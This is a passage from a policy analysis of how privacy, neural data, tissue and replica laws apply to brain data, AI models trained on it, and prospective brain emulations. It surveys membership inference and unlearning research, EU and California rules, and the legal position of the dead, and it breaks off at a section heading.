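Sant, Bajada and colleagues (2026), including Pernet, point out in *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026* that data protection is not an absolute right and that the EU also protects freedom of scientific research. They argue that constant updates and repeated requests for consent would burden small laboratories most, and that contacting patients again during a serious illness may distress them. They also object to the demand for a separate legal ground when researchers reuse data. The GDPR's preamble supports this objection, since it states that a compatible new use needs no separate ground.

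The group is less persuasive about health data. It argues that brain scans of healthy volunteers need not count as health data unless someone plans health research, because the possibility of a medical inference should not be enough. That rule is sensible for a laboratory that studies how people read, but it does not help one that releases its scans for training general-purpose models, many of which developers intend to adapt for diagnosis. Such scans would often be health data under the group's own test, which considers the methods that people "reasonably contemplated".

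The researchers' case is strongest for supervised research, and much of it does not apply to the headband company's licence. Science does not depend on a firm being free to sell its customers' sleep recordings without asking them, and the company can reach those customers through its app. Consent is harder to get for an old hospital archive, because many of the patients have died or moved away. For those archives, controlled access would preserve most of the scientific value. The EDPB gives the example of a network of hospitals that lets researchers use patient data under broad consent, with an ethics committee reviewing each project and the consent expiring after five years. Researchers are also working on their own rules, and at a workshop in Bavaria in July 2026 the International Brain Initiative's *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data* (2026) project began drafting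 a governance toolkit for scientists, companies and regulators. Controlled access would slow some projects, and it would come too late for the Temple recordings, which developers around the world have already copied and used.

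## Whether legal rights follow the data into a trained model

Suppose the woman with the EEG headband changes her mind about the licence. She asks the headband company, and the AI developer that bought her sleep recordings, to delete everything they hold about her. They can easily erase the files, but the developer has already trained a model on her recordings, which changed the model's weights. Whether she has any claim over those weights depends largely on what the developer built.

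It may have built a brain foundation model, to which she and thousands of other people each contributed a little data. It may have used brain recordings to improve an AI system that does something else, such as recognizing speech. Or it may have built a digital twin, fitted to her brain alone.

### Improving other AI with brain recordings

Speech models tend to track how words sound better than what they mean. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tried to correct this by training existing models to predict people's brain responses. They used fMRI scans of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of podcast stories, and trained models from three families, each model with about 90 million parameters.

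Moussa and colleagues first cut the audio into overlapping 16-second windows and matched them to the brain images, allowing ten seconds for the slow blood response. They kept only the parts of each brain that responded reliably when the person heard the same story again, which left 30,000 to 50,000 small blocks of tissue per person. Then they added an output layer to the speech model to predict how strongly each block would respond, based on the model's internal summary of the audio. They trained this layer and most of the original model to reduce the squared error between the prediction and the real scan. Because the reliable blocks differ from person to person, they repeated the process for each listener.

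In two of the three families, the tuned models matched activity in the brain's language regions about 30% better than the originals on a story left out of training. All three families also improved on every language task except recognizing emotion in a voice. When the researchers shuffled the scans so they no longer matched the audio, the improvement disappeared, so the models had learned from the scans and not just from extra training. The scans added less than 0.7% to the original training data.

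This is a striking gain from so little data, but it comes from eight people and fairly small models. Tuning the speech models to imitate text-based language models also helped on the same two tasks where brain-tuning helped most, so developers may be able to get some of the benefit without scanning anyone.

Some researchers hope that brain data could also make AI safer by training models to work through problems more as people do, so that they rely less on shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar situations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 proposal by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, would use neural recordings to guide both a model's answers and how it computes them, according to Hanley and colleagues. Brain-tuning offers some support, since the tuned models depended less on the sounds of words when predicting activity in language regions. But Moussa and colleagues did not test safety, and a model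 could process speech much as a person does and still behave badly.

### What outsiders can recover from a model

If nobody can extract information about the headband user from a model, the model poses less risk to her and, in Europe, she probably has no right to have it changed. Researchers use two kinds of attack to test whether such information can be extracted.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's recording tries to tell whether a developer trained the model on it. Models usually fit their training data a little better than new data, so an unusually small error suggests that the recording was used in training. If the developer trained only on epilepsy patients, a match reveals that the person has epilepsy.

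Hanley and colleagues knew of no such attack on a brain foundation model, only on narrower models. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) now reports one on systems built from three brain foundation models, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT. The attack scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it targeted the small classifier that a user adds on top of the pretrained model, so it doesn't settle whether anyone can identify the people whose recordings were used in pretraining, such as former hospital patients.

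The closest evidence on pretraining comes from models of heart recordings. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) describes attacks on these pretrained models that try to infer whether a person's recordings were in the training data. It also notes that models can leak this information even when they show no ordinary sign of overfitting, so developers cannot rely on the usual quality checks to rule out a leak. Heart and brain signals differ, but developers pretrain models of both in similar ways, so brain models probably leak this information too.

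Some services may share an embedding, the list of numbers a model produces to summarize a recording, instead of the recording itself. Tai's main finding is a different leak: an attacker could partly recover the strength of a person's brain rhythms from embeddings, including for people who were not in the attacker's data. An attack developed on one model also worked on the other two after a simple conversion. None of the defences Tai tried closed this leak while keeping the embeddings useful. The effect was sometimes small, and Tai did not reconstruct raw EEG or identify strangers. But rhythm strengths can help distinguish people, and embeddings sometimes revealed identity when the attacker had other recordings of the same people to compare.

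This leak affects anyone whose recording is run through the model, whether or not a developer trained on it. The headband user should therefore ask the company to delete her embeddings too, which should be straightforward if it stores them by customer.

The other type of attack exploits memorization, in which a model retains a training example closely enough to reproduce it. Researchers have extracted personal contact details from language models this way. Hanley and colleagues think brain foundation models probably memorize too, but nobody knows how much, or how to extract the data. An attacker might supply part of someone's EEG and see whether the model completes it correctly. Pretraining teaches a model to do this kind of completion, but the attacker would already need part of the recording, and would struggle to tell whether the model had memorized the rest or guessed it well. Models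 trained on both EEG and health records could be more vulnerable, since an attacker might be able to query them in words.

Headband customers may be at greater risk than research volunteers. The people whose recordings trained the EEG model REVE contributed an average of about 2.4 hours each. A customer who wears a headband for eight hours a night produces over 2,900 hours in a year. Language models memorize repeated text more readily, and one person's nights resemble each other, so a model trained on all of a customer's recordings might retain an unusual amount of information about that customer. Nobody seems to have tested this.

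The federated learning that Yuste and Goering recommended would not remove the risk. Her device would still send model updates to the developer, and *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that these can also reveal training samples or personal attributes.

### California's AB 1008

California has addressed trained models directly in its privacy law. AB 1008, which Governor Newsom signed on 28 September 2024, amends the definition of personal information in the state's consumer privacy act. Under the amended definition, personal information can exist in physical formats such as paper, digital formats such as video files, and "abstract digital formats", which include compressed or encrypted files, metadata and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

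Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the bill changed the law. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, told the board of the state's privacy agency that it underscored existing law. The technology trade association CCIA (2024), in a coalition letter asking for a veto, argued that the bill would create confusion where there had been none, partly because it did not define "AI systems". Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, also find the wording ambiguous.

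The biggest uncertainty is what "capable of outputting" covers. A model that calculates a stress score outputs personal information about whoever is wearing the headband, so the phrase, read literally, covers that model even if it reveals nothing about the people whose recordings trained it. A more sensible reading is that a system contains a particular person's information only if it can output information about that person. A headband user whose recordings trained the developer's model would then have to show that the model can produce something linked to her.

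Even then, AB 1008 does not specify what the company must do. California's right of deletion covers personal information that a business collected from the consumer, and a developer could argue that it created the weights itself. She could answer that the weights hold her information in another format, which is what the amendment was meant to cover. The headband company must tell firms that bought her data to delete it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer facing the cost of retraining would invoke that exception.

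### The European test

In Europe, people's rights over a trained model depend on whether its weights are personal data under the GDPR. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), concluded that a language model's weights are not. Language models break text into fragments called tokens, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights record how these fragments relate to each other, and the commissioner argued that none of this concerns a particular Mia Müller. The paper also argued that extracting training data would usually take disproportionate effort and might be illegal. On this view, people could demand access to, or deletion of, personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not anything in the model itself.

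Five months later, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected any general rule of this kind. It says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that regulators must examine each model separately. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract that person's data from the weights or obtain it, deliberately or not, by querying the model. A public model needs stronger evidence of anonymity than one that only a few employees can access.

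The developer has to supply that evidence. The EDPB expects tests against membership inference, reconstruction and other known attacks, and notes that passing a test proves resistance only to the attack tested. Making the developer responsible helps the headband user, who could not run such tests herself. But the opinion doesn't analyse the special rules for health data, which will often apply to brain recordings.

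The Hamburg view fits EEG even less well than it fits text, because the fragment "ller" appears in thousands of names, while 30 seconds of brain activity can be enough to tell people apart. Training still blends those recordings, so a brain foundation model might well be anonymous, but a developer could not show this just by explaining how the model works.

Hamburg's commissioner may no longer hold this view. In May 2025 a consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch reports in *AI hot mess*, citing two people who were present, that the commissioner abandoned his earlier position at the hearing. The court let Meta go ahead. Two months later, Germany's federal data protection commissioner said in a press release (BfDI, 2025) that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.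 The country's regulators have also asked jointly, as the Datenschutzkonferenz, for legislation on running models that have memorized personal data, which suggests they find the existing law inadequate.

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases and reached different answers. In a 2025 case against OpenAI, a Munich court accepted that song lyrics can become embedded in a model's weights and remain retrievable, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The court ruled the same way in July 2026 in a case against the music generator Suno. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that a work counts as copied if the parameters hold it in a form that technical means can make perceptible. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) stresses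 that the Suno judgment is not final. A British court, by contrast, found that an image generator's weights do not store the images, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* notes.

Hacker (2026) calls the personal data question "structurally parallel" to this one. The parallel would help the headband user only if someone could make the model produce a recognizable stretch of her EEG. The Munich judges inferred memorization from long outputs that closely matched the originals, and no one yet knows whether a brain foundation model can produce such a match.

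### Removing one person's data after training

The surest way to remove the headband user's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without her recordings. This costs about as much as the original training, which is hard to justify for one request. A developer can prepare for requests by dividing the recordings among several smaller models and combining their answers. It then has to retrain only the model that used her data, though the combined system may be less accurate. A cheaper compromise is to leave her recordings out of the next version, but the old version remains in use until then, and nobody can recall copies already released to the public.

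Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. The developer might train the model a little further so that its error rises on her recordings but stays low on everyone else's. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it is hard to prove that it worked. Developers often check by running a membership inference attack before and after. If the attack could barely detect her recordings before, its failure afterwards is little evidence that the unlearning worked. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026), summarizing guidance from the federal commissioner, explains that personal information is embedded in a model as statistical patterns, which makes it difficult to find, change or remove. A filter that blocks certain answers is easier to add, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with direct access to the model could get around it.

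Under the EDPB's opinion, a regulator that finds a model was trained unlawfully may also order the company to erase the affected data or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator has to consider the harm, the amount of data and whether the developer could retrain the model instead. One person's complaint would rarely justify destroying a model trained on data from 25,000 people. An order to destroy the model would be much more likely if the company had used all its customers' recordings without a legal basis.

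Under the opinion, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use, so the original breach would not by itself make that use unlawful. A regulator could still punish the training and might order erasure. This gives developers a good reason to make models anonymous, but it also leaves a large gap in the law, because they can keep much of what they gained from breaking it.

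In several settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to destroy models. In 2021 it accused the photo app Everalbum of keeping the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The company had to delete those pictures and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

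Everalbum is a good precedent for a headband company that promises to delete recordings and then trains on them. But both companies settled, so the cases did not establish how far a court would let the Commission go. The Commission also chooses which companies to pursue, so the headband user could report a broken promise but could not force the agency to act. If the company had disclosed the training and got her consent, there might be no broken promise to report.

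### What deletion would achieve for each product

If the developer built a brain foundation model, the headband user could generally get her recordings deleted but could rarely force a change to the model. In the EU, the developer would normally have to delete her files once she withdrew consent, unless it had another legal ground for keeping them. But withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful, and the developer would have to change the model only if it still contained her personal data. The developer would have to produce evidence that the model did not, and she could ask a regulator to check. In California, she would probably need to show that the model could output something about her, which she has no practical way of doing.

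Her right would be weakest against a brain-tuned speech model. Headband EEG would be an unlikely source of training data, because brain-tuning requires a record of what the person was hearing and the published experiment used fMRI. But suppose she had listened to audiobooks in a scanner for the developer. Once the developer removes the layer that predicts brain responses, the product takes in speech and outputs, for instance, a transcript. Probably no one could recover her brain activity from the product, so neither AB 1008 nor the EDPB's test would help her much. Her scans may have improved the product, but privacy law only protects information about her and doesn't give her a share in the product.

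Deletion might be technically easy in this case. Moussa and colleagues tuned a separate version of each model for each listener, so a developer using their method could delete one listener's version and keep the rest. If the developer had instead tuned one model on many people's data, it would face the same retraining problem as the developer of a foundation model.

The system is much more personal before the developer removes the prediction layer, because it can predict how tens of thousands of places in her brain would respond to a new story. That makes it a simple digital twin of part of her brain, and her rights over it are much stronger. Whether she can demand its deletion could therefore depend on whether the developer kept that layer.

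A full digital twin is the clearest case for deletion. It is meant to describe one person, so nobody has to find her data among thousands of other people's. The EDPB concludes that a model adjusted to mimic a person's voice from recordings of that person cannot be anonymous, and a twin that mimics her brain's responses is a close analogy. The twin is also a very clear example of an AI system capable of outputting personal information under AB 1008. The company could still argue in California that it created the twin instead of collecting it from her, but if that argument succeeded, AB 1008 would do very little for deletion.

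The company could also delete the twin without retraining anything or affecting another customer's service, so it would struggle to argue that deletion takes disproportionate effort. Removing her name from the twin would not be enough, because someone with another recording of her might be able to match the twin's predictions to that recording.

Developers may make twins by adapting a foundation model to each customer. To erase her twin, the company would then delete the part fitted to her and keep the shared model. If it had also used her recordings to train the shared model, she would have only the weaker claim against that model. She should also ask the company to erase the twin's stored predictions, since it could delete the twin and keep a list of the advertisements the twin responded to.

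Her rights would be weaker if a hospital had built the twin to plan her treatment. HIPAA lets American patients see their records and ask for corrections, but gives them no general right to have records deleted. European hospitals often have to keep medical records for years, and the GDPR allows for this. The rule makes sense because a doctor who relied on a twin to choose an operation may later have to explain the choice. The hospital could keep the twin for that purpose and still be barred from licensing it to anyone else.

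## Whether the laws cover the scans an emulation would need

Developers build foundation models and digital twins from recordings of brain activity. A whole brain emulation would also need a detailed scan of the brain's structure, which present methods can produce only by slicing the brain. The first people to be emulated are therefore likely to be dead. Neural data statutes mostly protect measurements of brain activity, and privacy law mostly protects living people, so these scans could fall outside both.

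### What an emulation would require

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides brain emulation into three stages. The first is scanning a preserved brain finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to the next. The second is turning the images into a model that includes each neuron's type and the strength of its synapses. The third is running that model inside a simulated body and environment.

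The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain, from whole regions down to quantum physics. Most experts at the workshop behind it expected an emulation to need level four, five or six, though nobody yet knows which. Level four is a network of simplified neurons that fire or stay silent, level five adds the electrical currents within each cell, and level six adds the concentrations of the cell's chemicals.

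Zanichelli and colleagues put more weight on recordings from living brains, and an experiment on worms shows why. Researchers activated neurons with light and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signal often took a different path from the one the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch.

Nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with small animals. Scientists would collect complete maps and recordings from these animals, learn how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then apply those rules to a scan of a larger brain. If this works, a company might copy a person without recording that person's brain activity, and a law that covers only recordings of brain activity would not apply.

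People who hope for this can arrange to have their brains preserved. In aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, technicians lock the brain's proteins in place by pumping a chemical through its blood vessels, then cool the brain for long-term storage. This permanently stops all brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* argues that long-term memories would survive because they depend on structure. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain falls electrically silent, and the patients wake up with their memories largely intact. Some avalanche survivors have also kept their memories after long periods without blood flow to the brain. These cases are good evidence that memory does not need continuous activity. But those brains started working again by themselves, so the cases don't show that anyone could read the same memories from fixed tissue.

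### Worm, fly, mouse and human

The table shows how far researchers had got with four species. The figures for the worm, mouse and human date from 2025.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Single neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in several animals | About half | Crawling and simple sensing |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000, including the nerve cord | All | Many, but never the whole brain cell by cell | Parts of feeding and grooming |
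| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million, at low speed | Single brain regions |
| Human | About 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 with the finest probes | Simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

The worm is a reason not to expect too much from a wiring map. Scientists published the first map of its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work, and still have not emulated it. The worm twists as it crawls, which makes its neurons hard to follow, and nobody has recorded 90% of them at once.

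Research has advanced fastest on the fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Researchers had already used an earlier map of a female fly's brain to build a model in which all neurons had identical properties. They adjusted only one number, which set how strongly every synapse acted. The model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming right.

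In March 2026, Michael Andregg, the chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, made a much bolder claim based on that model. He wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly" above a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system more modestly. Virtual dust or sugar activates sensory neurons in the brain model, which runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a few output neurons and sends commands such as "turn" or "groom" to a separate body model, whose movements change what the fly senses next. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the visual activity in the video had little effect on behaviour.

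*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that other researchers had already trained the body model to walk and groom. A short script that told it to groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. This is a decisive objection to the word "uploaded", though the brain model may still be doing something interesting. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, has called for agreed tests of such claims. These tests would also help legislators, since a law about emulations would need to distinguish them from animations. Eon Systems also aims to upload people, and promises in its *Announcement* (2026) that a successful upload "should feel like you".

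After the male fly map came out, hobbyists made virtual flies play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The game-playing fly had learned one song and could not play others. Mineault notes that a connectome leaves out the exact strength of synapses, their delays, and the electrical properties of each cell. The male fly map includes the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked, so future virtual flies may depend less on ready-made bodies.

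*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the most important mouse dataset, which comes from the MICrONS project. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same cubic millimetre of its brain. The volume contains over 500 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals out of its cells. An emulation needs this pairing of activity and structure from one animal, but the dataset covers only a tiny part of the brain.

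### Costs and forecasts

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish has cost roughly $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall to around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the cost of a human map to about $86 billion.

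Estimates for mapping a mouse brain show how uncertain the cost and timing are. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust put proofreading alone at $7–21 billion and the whole job at up to 17 years. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, cites an estimate of 10 to 15 years. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks $100 million and five years might be enough, using new methods that swell the tissue, label each neuron with its own colour and trace the fibres with AI. Nobody has shown that these three methods work together on a whole brain. AI can make the tracing much faster, but technicians will still have to fix, stain and image the tissue.

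The best evidence on expert opinion is *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of 312 neuroscientists. The median respondent gave a probability of about 40% that someone could in theory create an emulation from a well-preserved brain. The median estimates for when emulation would arrive were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. Schons expects a human emulation "in the next few decades".

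The 40% figure is not a consensus. Respondents' estimates of the chance that a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode some memories clustered around 10% and 75%. About 71% agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in neural connections and their strengths, but they disagreed about how fine a scan would have to be. Only 7% to 12% of the scientists who received the survey replied, and one author works for a foundation in the preservation field. The respondents answered in autumn 2024, before AI's recent advances in research, so their dates for the mapping could well be too late, though faster AI does not supply the missing measurements of how living cells behave.

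Even if the median forecast for humans is right, the law matters before then, because preserved brains can last for decades. The terms on which people hand them over may govern what happens to them when the technology arrives.

### The word "activity" in the statutes

The largest mapped piece of human brain came from a living patient, so the question of whether the laws cover scans of brain structure can arise while the person is still alive. For example, the woman with the EEG headband might have epilepsy surgery, and a company might map the tissue that the surgeon removes. The next table compares the wording of the main laws and standards.

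| Law or standard | Wording that matters | Covers the wiring map? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Information from measuring the "activity" of the nervous system | Probably not |
| Connecticut and Vermont (S.71) | Information from measuring the "activity" of the central nervous system | Probably not |
| Colorado, neural data | Information from measuring the "activity" of the nervous system | Probably not |
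| Colorado, biological data | Data on "neural properties, compositions, or activities" | Only if someone uses it for identification |
| Montana | Also includes data associated with the activity of neurons or glial cells | Arguable |
| Vermont (Act 101) | "Mental and neural data privacy", with no definition | Possibly, but the act imposes no duties |
| Chile's constitution | "Brain activity" and information that comes from it | Arguable |
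| OECD and UNESCO | Both name structure as well as function | Yes, but neither is binding |
| GDPR | Any information about an identifiable living person | Yes |

Her lawyer could argue that a wiring map does measure activity, because learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others, so the map would record what her neurons had done. Courts in most states would probably reject this argument, because the map would measure the effects of activity rather than the activity itself. The argument has a better chance in Montana, where data need only be "associated" with neural activity, and under Chile's amendment, which protects information that comes from brain activity.

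Some scans of dead tissue do measure activity. Many neurons make a protein called c-Fos after firing strongly, and researchers can stain for it to see which cells were active in the hour or two before the tissue was fixed. A map with that stain would contain a small amount of neural data even under California's definition. A company could avoid this by leaving the stain out.

Of the binding US neural data laws, Colorado's comes closest to covering brain structure. Its wider category of biological data clearly includes the composition of neural tissue, but only when the data is used, or intended to be used, for identification. A company that wants to copy someone could argue that it already knows who the person is and doesn't need to identify them. On the more natural reading, the law would cover a brain scan used to unlock a phone but not one used to copy the phone's owner, though that would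 be a strange result.

The obvious fix is to add "structure" to the definitions, as the OECD and UNESCO have done. This would also cover every ordinary MRI scan, including those that private clinics sell to healthy customers. Those scans reveal a good deal about health, so asking for consent is reasonable. A narrower definition would cover only scans that show individual cells or synapses. That would be easier for clinics, but the threshold could become outdated as scanners improve.

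### Health and genetic privacy laws

General health privacy law fills much of the gap while she is alive. HIPAA protects the tissue results that her hospital holds under her name. Under the GDPR, a map of tissue removed to treat epilepsy is almost certainly health data. Many US states treat data that reveal a diagnosis as sensitive, and Delaware's rule on inferences would apply if a company used the map to identify a mental illness. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers many companies outside HIPAA. It requires consent to collect more health data than a requested service needs, and it lets people sue.

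These laws have the same weakness for brain tissue as for EEG archives, because a hospital can remove a patient's name and share the images for research. This is fairly safe for a cubic millimetre of tissue, since nobody has another scan of the same cells to compare. A map of her whole brain would also show its folds, which someone could match to an ordinary MRI scan labelled with her name. If the map were ever used to build a working emulation, its operators could presumably learn her name by asking it.

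Genetic privacy laws protect information about genes, and a wiring diagram of the brain is not genetic information. These laws become relevant if a company also reads genetic material in the tissue, which can help to identify cell types and predict how cells signal. A headband maker probably has no duties under Montana's law because it handles no genetic data, but a brain-mapping company that reads genetic material could be an "entity" under the act. It would then have duties over the person's genetic data, and over the map too if a court accepted that the map was neurotechnology data.

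### When the subject is dead

Most of these protections don't apply to a scan of the whole brain, because the person has died. The GDPR's preamble says that it does not apply to data about the dead, though member states may make their own rules. Denmark applies the regulation for ten years after death. Spain and Italy let relatives and certain others exercise some of the dead person's rights. France lets people leave instructions about their data and name someone to carry them out.

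The French approach is the most useful for brain scans because it follows the person's own wishes. Relatives may disagree about whether to copy someone who has died, and they may not know what that person wanted. But all these rules concern data protection rights designed for accounts and records. The right to correct inaccurate data, for example, makes little sense for a map of a brain.

Some data about the dead are also data about the living. A scan of a dead woman's brain might reveal an inherited disease that her daughter shares, and the daughter could then invoke the GDPR herself. If anyone could read memories from the scan, everyone the woman remembered might be able to do the same. That would give her family some control over the scan, but only to protect their own privacy, not hers.

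US state privacy laws generally give rights to a "consumer" who is a resident of the state. They rarely specify what happens to those rights when the consumer dies, and they usually give executors no express power to demand access or deletion. A judge might let an executor finish a request that the consumer made while alive, but would be much less likely to treat the dead person as a resident whose consent a company needs for a scan made years later. The common law offers little help, since in most states only a living person can sue for invasion of privacy, apart from claims about the commercial use of a name or likeness.

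HIPAA provides more protection, covering a patient's records for 50 years after death and letting the executor or another personal representative exercise the patient's rights. But a hospital may give the records to researchers without the family's permission if the researchers confirm that they need them to study dead people. The federal rules on human research do not apply to such studies, because they define a human subject as a living individual. A company that only preserves brains is not normally a health care provider under HIPAA, so the law would not cover its files.

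HIPAA's fifty years of protection after death may also be too short. If the woman died in 2026, it would end in 2076, almost half a century before the median neuroscientist expects anyone to emulate a human. A time limit makes sense for most medical records because the information eventually can no longer hurt anyone, but a brain scan would reveal more as technology improved.

### Gifts of tissue and contracts for preservation

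Tissue law is stronger than privacy law here because it applies specifically to the dead. Nearly every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets people donate their bodies or organs for transplantation, therapy, research or education. The gift takes effect at death, and relatives generally cannot cancel it.

Cryonics organisations, which store bodies or heads at very low temperatures in the hope of future revival, rely on these statutes. Orville Richardson had arranged for the Alcor Life Extension Foundation to preserve his head, but his brother and sister buried him instead. In 2010 an Iowa appeals court treated his arrangement as an anatomical gift and ruled for Alcor, even though that meant digging up the body. A person's decision to be preserved can therefore override the family's objections.

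The act also lets a person sign a refusal that stops relatives from donating her brain after death. If she leaves no instructions, her spouse or adult children can give it for research without mentioning emulation. A signed refusal is therefore the simplest protection an American has against a lawful scan, although it also rules out ordinary brain research unless she words it carefully.

The gift statutes are weak here because they govern tissue and contain very little about data. A donor can limit her gift to research on dementia, and the laboratory would have to respect that limit when it used the brain. Once it has imaged the slices, it can copy the images without moving any tissue, and the act does not specify whether her restriction applies to them. Her executor could argue that using the images for something else evades the terms of the gift, but a third party who downloaded them from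 a public archive would not have agreed to those terms.

England has a similar gap. The Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent to store and use a dead person's tissue for research, and breaking the rule can be a crime. But the Act regulates material that contains cells, so it does not cover images of brain slices.

A preservation contract could fill the gap by specifying who may scan the brain, whether the company may share the images, and whether anyone may run a model made from them. Consent to storage should not count as consent to all of this. Someone might want revival in a biological body but object to a digital copy, or accept one copy but not many.

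Contracts are unreliable over such long periods. The customer is dead and cannot complain about a breach, her executor's job normally ends when the estate is settled, and the company may fail. In the 1970s a cryonics group in California ran out of money and let nine bodies thaw. A trust with its own funds and a person appointed to enforce its terms would last longer than an ordinary contract. But those terms would be hard to enforce against a stranger who obtained the scan in a bankruptcy sale or a hack. To cover that case, legislators would have to require anyone holding the scan to have proof of the dead person's consent before using it to build a copy.

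### Digital replicas of the dead

Several states restrict computer-generated imitations of dead people. California's AB 1836, in force since 2025, forbids certain uses of a digital replica of a dead "personality" in films, recordings and similar works without the rights holder's consent. The protection lasts for 70 years after death, and violators owe damages of at least $10,000. But the law covers only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, so it excludes nearly everyone whose brain activity has been recorded by an EEG headband.

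Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects every individual's name, photograph, voice and likeness. The right passes to heirs for at least ten years and can continue for as long as they use it commercially. The act also covers software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in 2025, would create a federal right over digital replicas, lasting up to 70 years after death.

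All three are about how a person looked and sounded. If a company gave an emulation the woman's face and voice and put it in an advertisement, her heirs might have a good claim in Tennessee. If the emulation answered only in text, or ran privately while the company studied her reactions, it probably wouldn't contain a replica as these laws define one. The company could have copied her memories and character without copying anything these laws protect.

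Unlike neural data statutes, replica laws expressly continue after death and apply to the finished imitation, whatever data went into it. Legislators could extend them from voice and likeness to systems built to reproduce a particular person's memories or decisions. But a wider law could also restrict biographies, novels and historical simulations, which imitate the dead too. It would need broader exceptions than those in California's law, which cover works such as documentaries and satire.

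### Imitation from a lifetime of records

A company could skip the scan and build an imitation of the woman from data collected while she was alive, such as thirty years of messages, her voice, her videos and the nightly recordings from her headband. Like the language model trained on a diary, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

Better brain recordings can narrow the gap, at least in animals. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model trained on activity in the mouse visual cortex that could predict how the cortex would respond to unfamiliar kinds of images. Its shared core was trained on about 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, and could then be adapted to a new mouse without a wiring map. The model imitates a small part of the brain impressively well, but it does not contain the mouse's memories, and it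 relied on recordings of tens of thousands of single neurons, which nobody can make in people.

While the woman is alive, the laws protect the data used for a rough imitation better than they protect a structural scan. Some neural data statutes cover her headband recordings, and general privacy laws cover her messages, but the neural data statutes mostly don't cover the scan that a faithful copy would need. That is a reasonable priority in 2026, when only the imitation is possible, but the statutes have no end date, and scans made now could still exist if faithful copying becomes possible.

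Her death removes most of this advantage. Digital asset laws in most US states let an executor manage a dead person's accounts, but the executor generally gets the contents of private messages only if she agreed to that while alive. This stops relatives from simply handing her correspondence to a chatbot company. The laws do much less to restrict a company that already holds her messages and wants to build the chatbot itself. Its main constraint may be the terms she accepted when she opened the account.

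## Who would hold the rights once a copy is running

With present scanning methods, the first people to be emulated would be dead before their copies ran. But suppose a later scanner leaves the brain intact, and a European company uses it to emulate the woman with the EEG headband. She signs a consent form, has the scan and goes home, while a program with her memories starts running on the company's server. Data protection law is based on the assumption that data have no interests of their own, but this program might have some.

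### The copy as the woman's personal data

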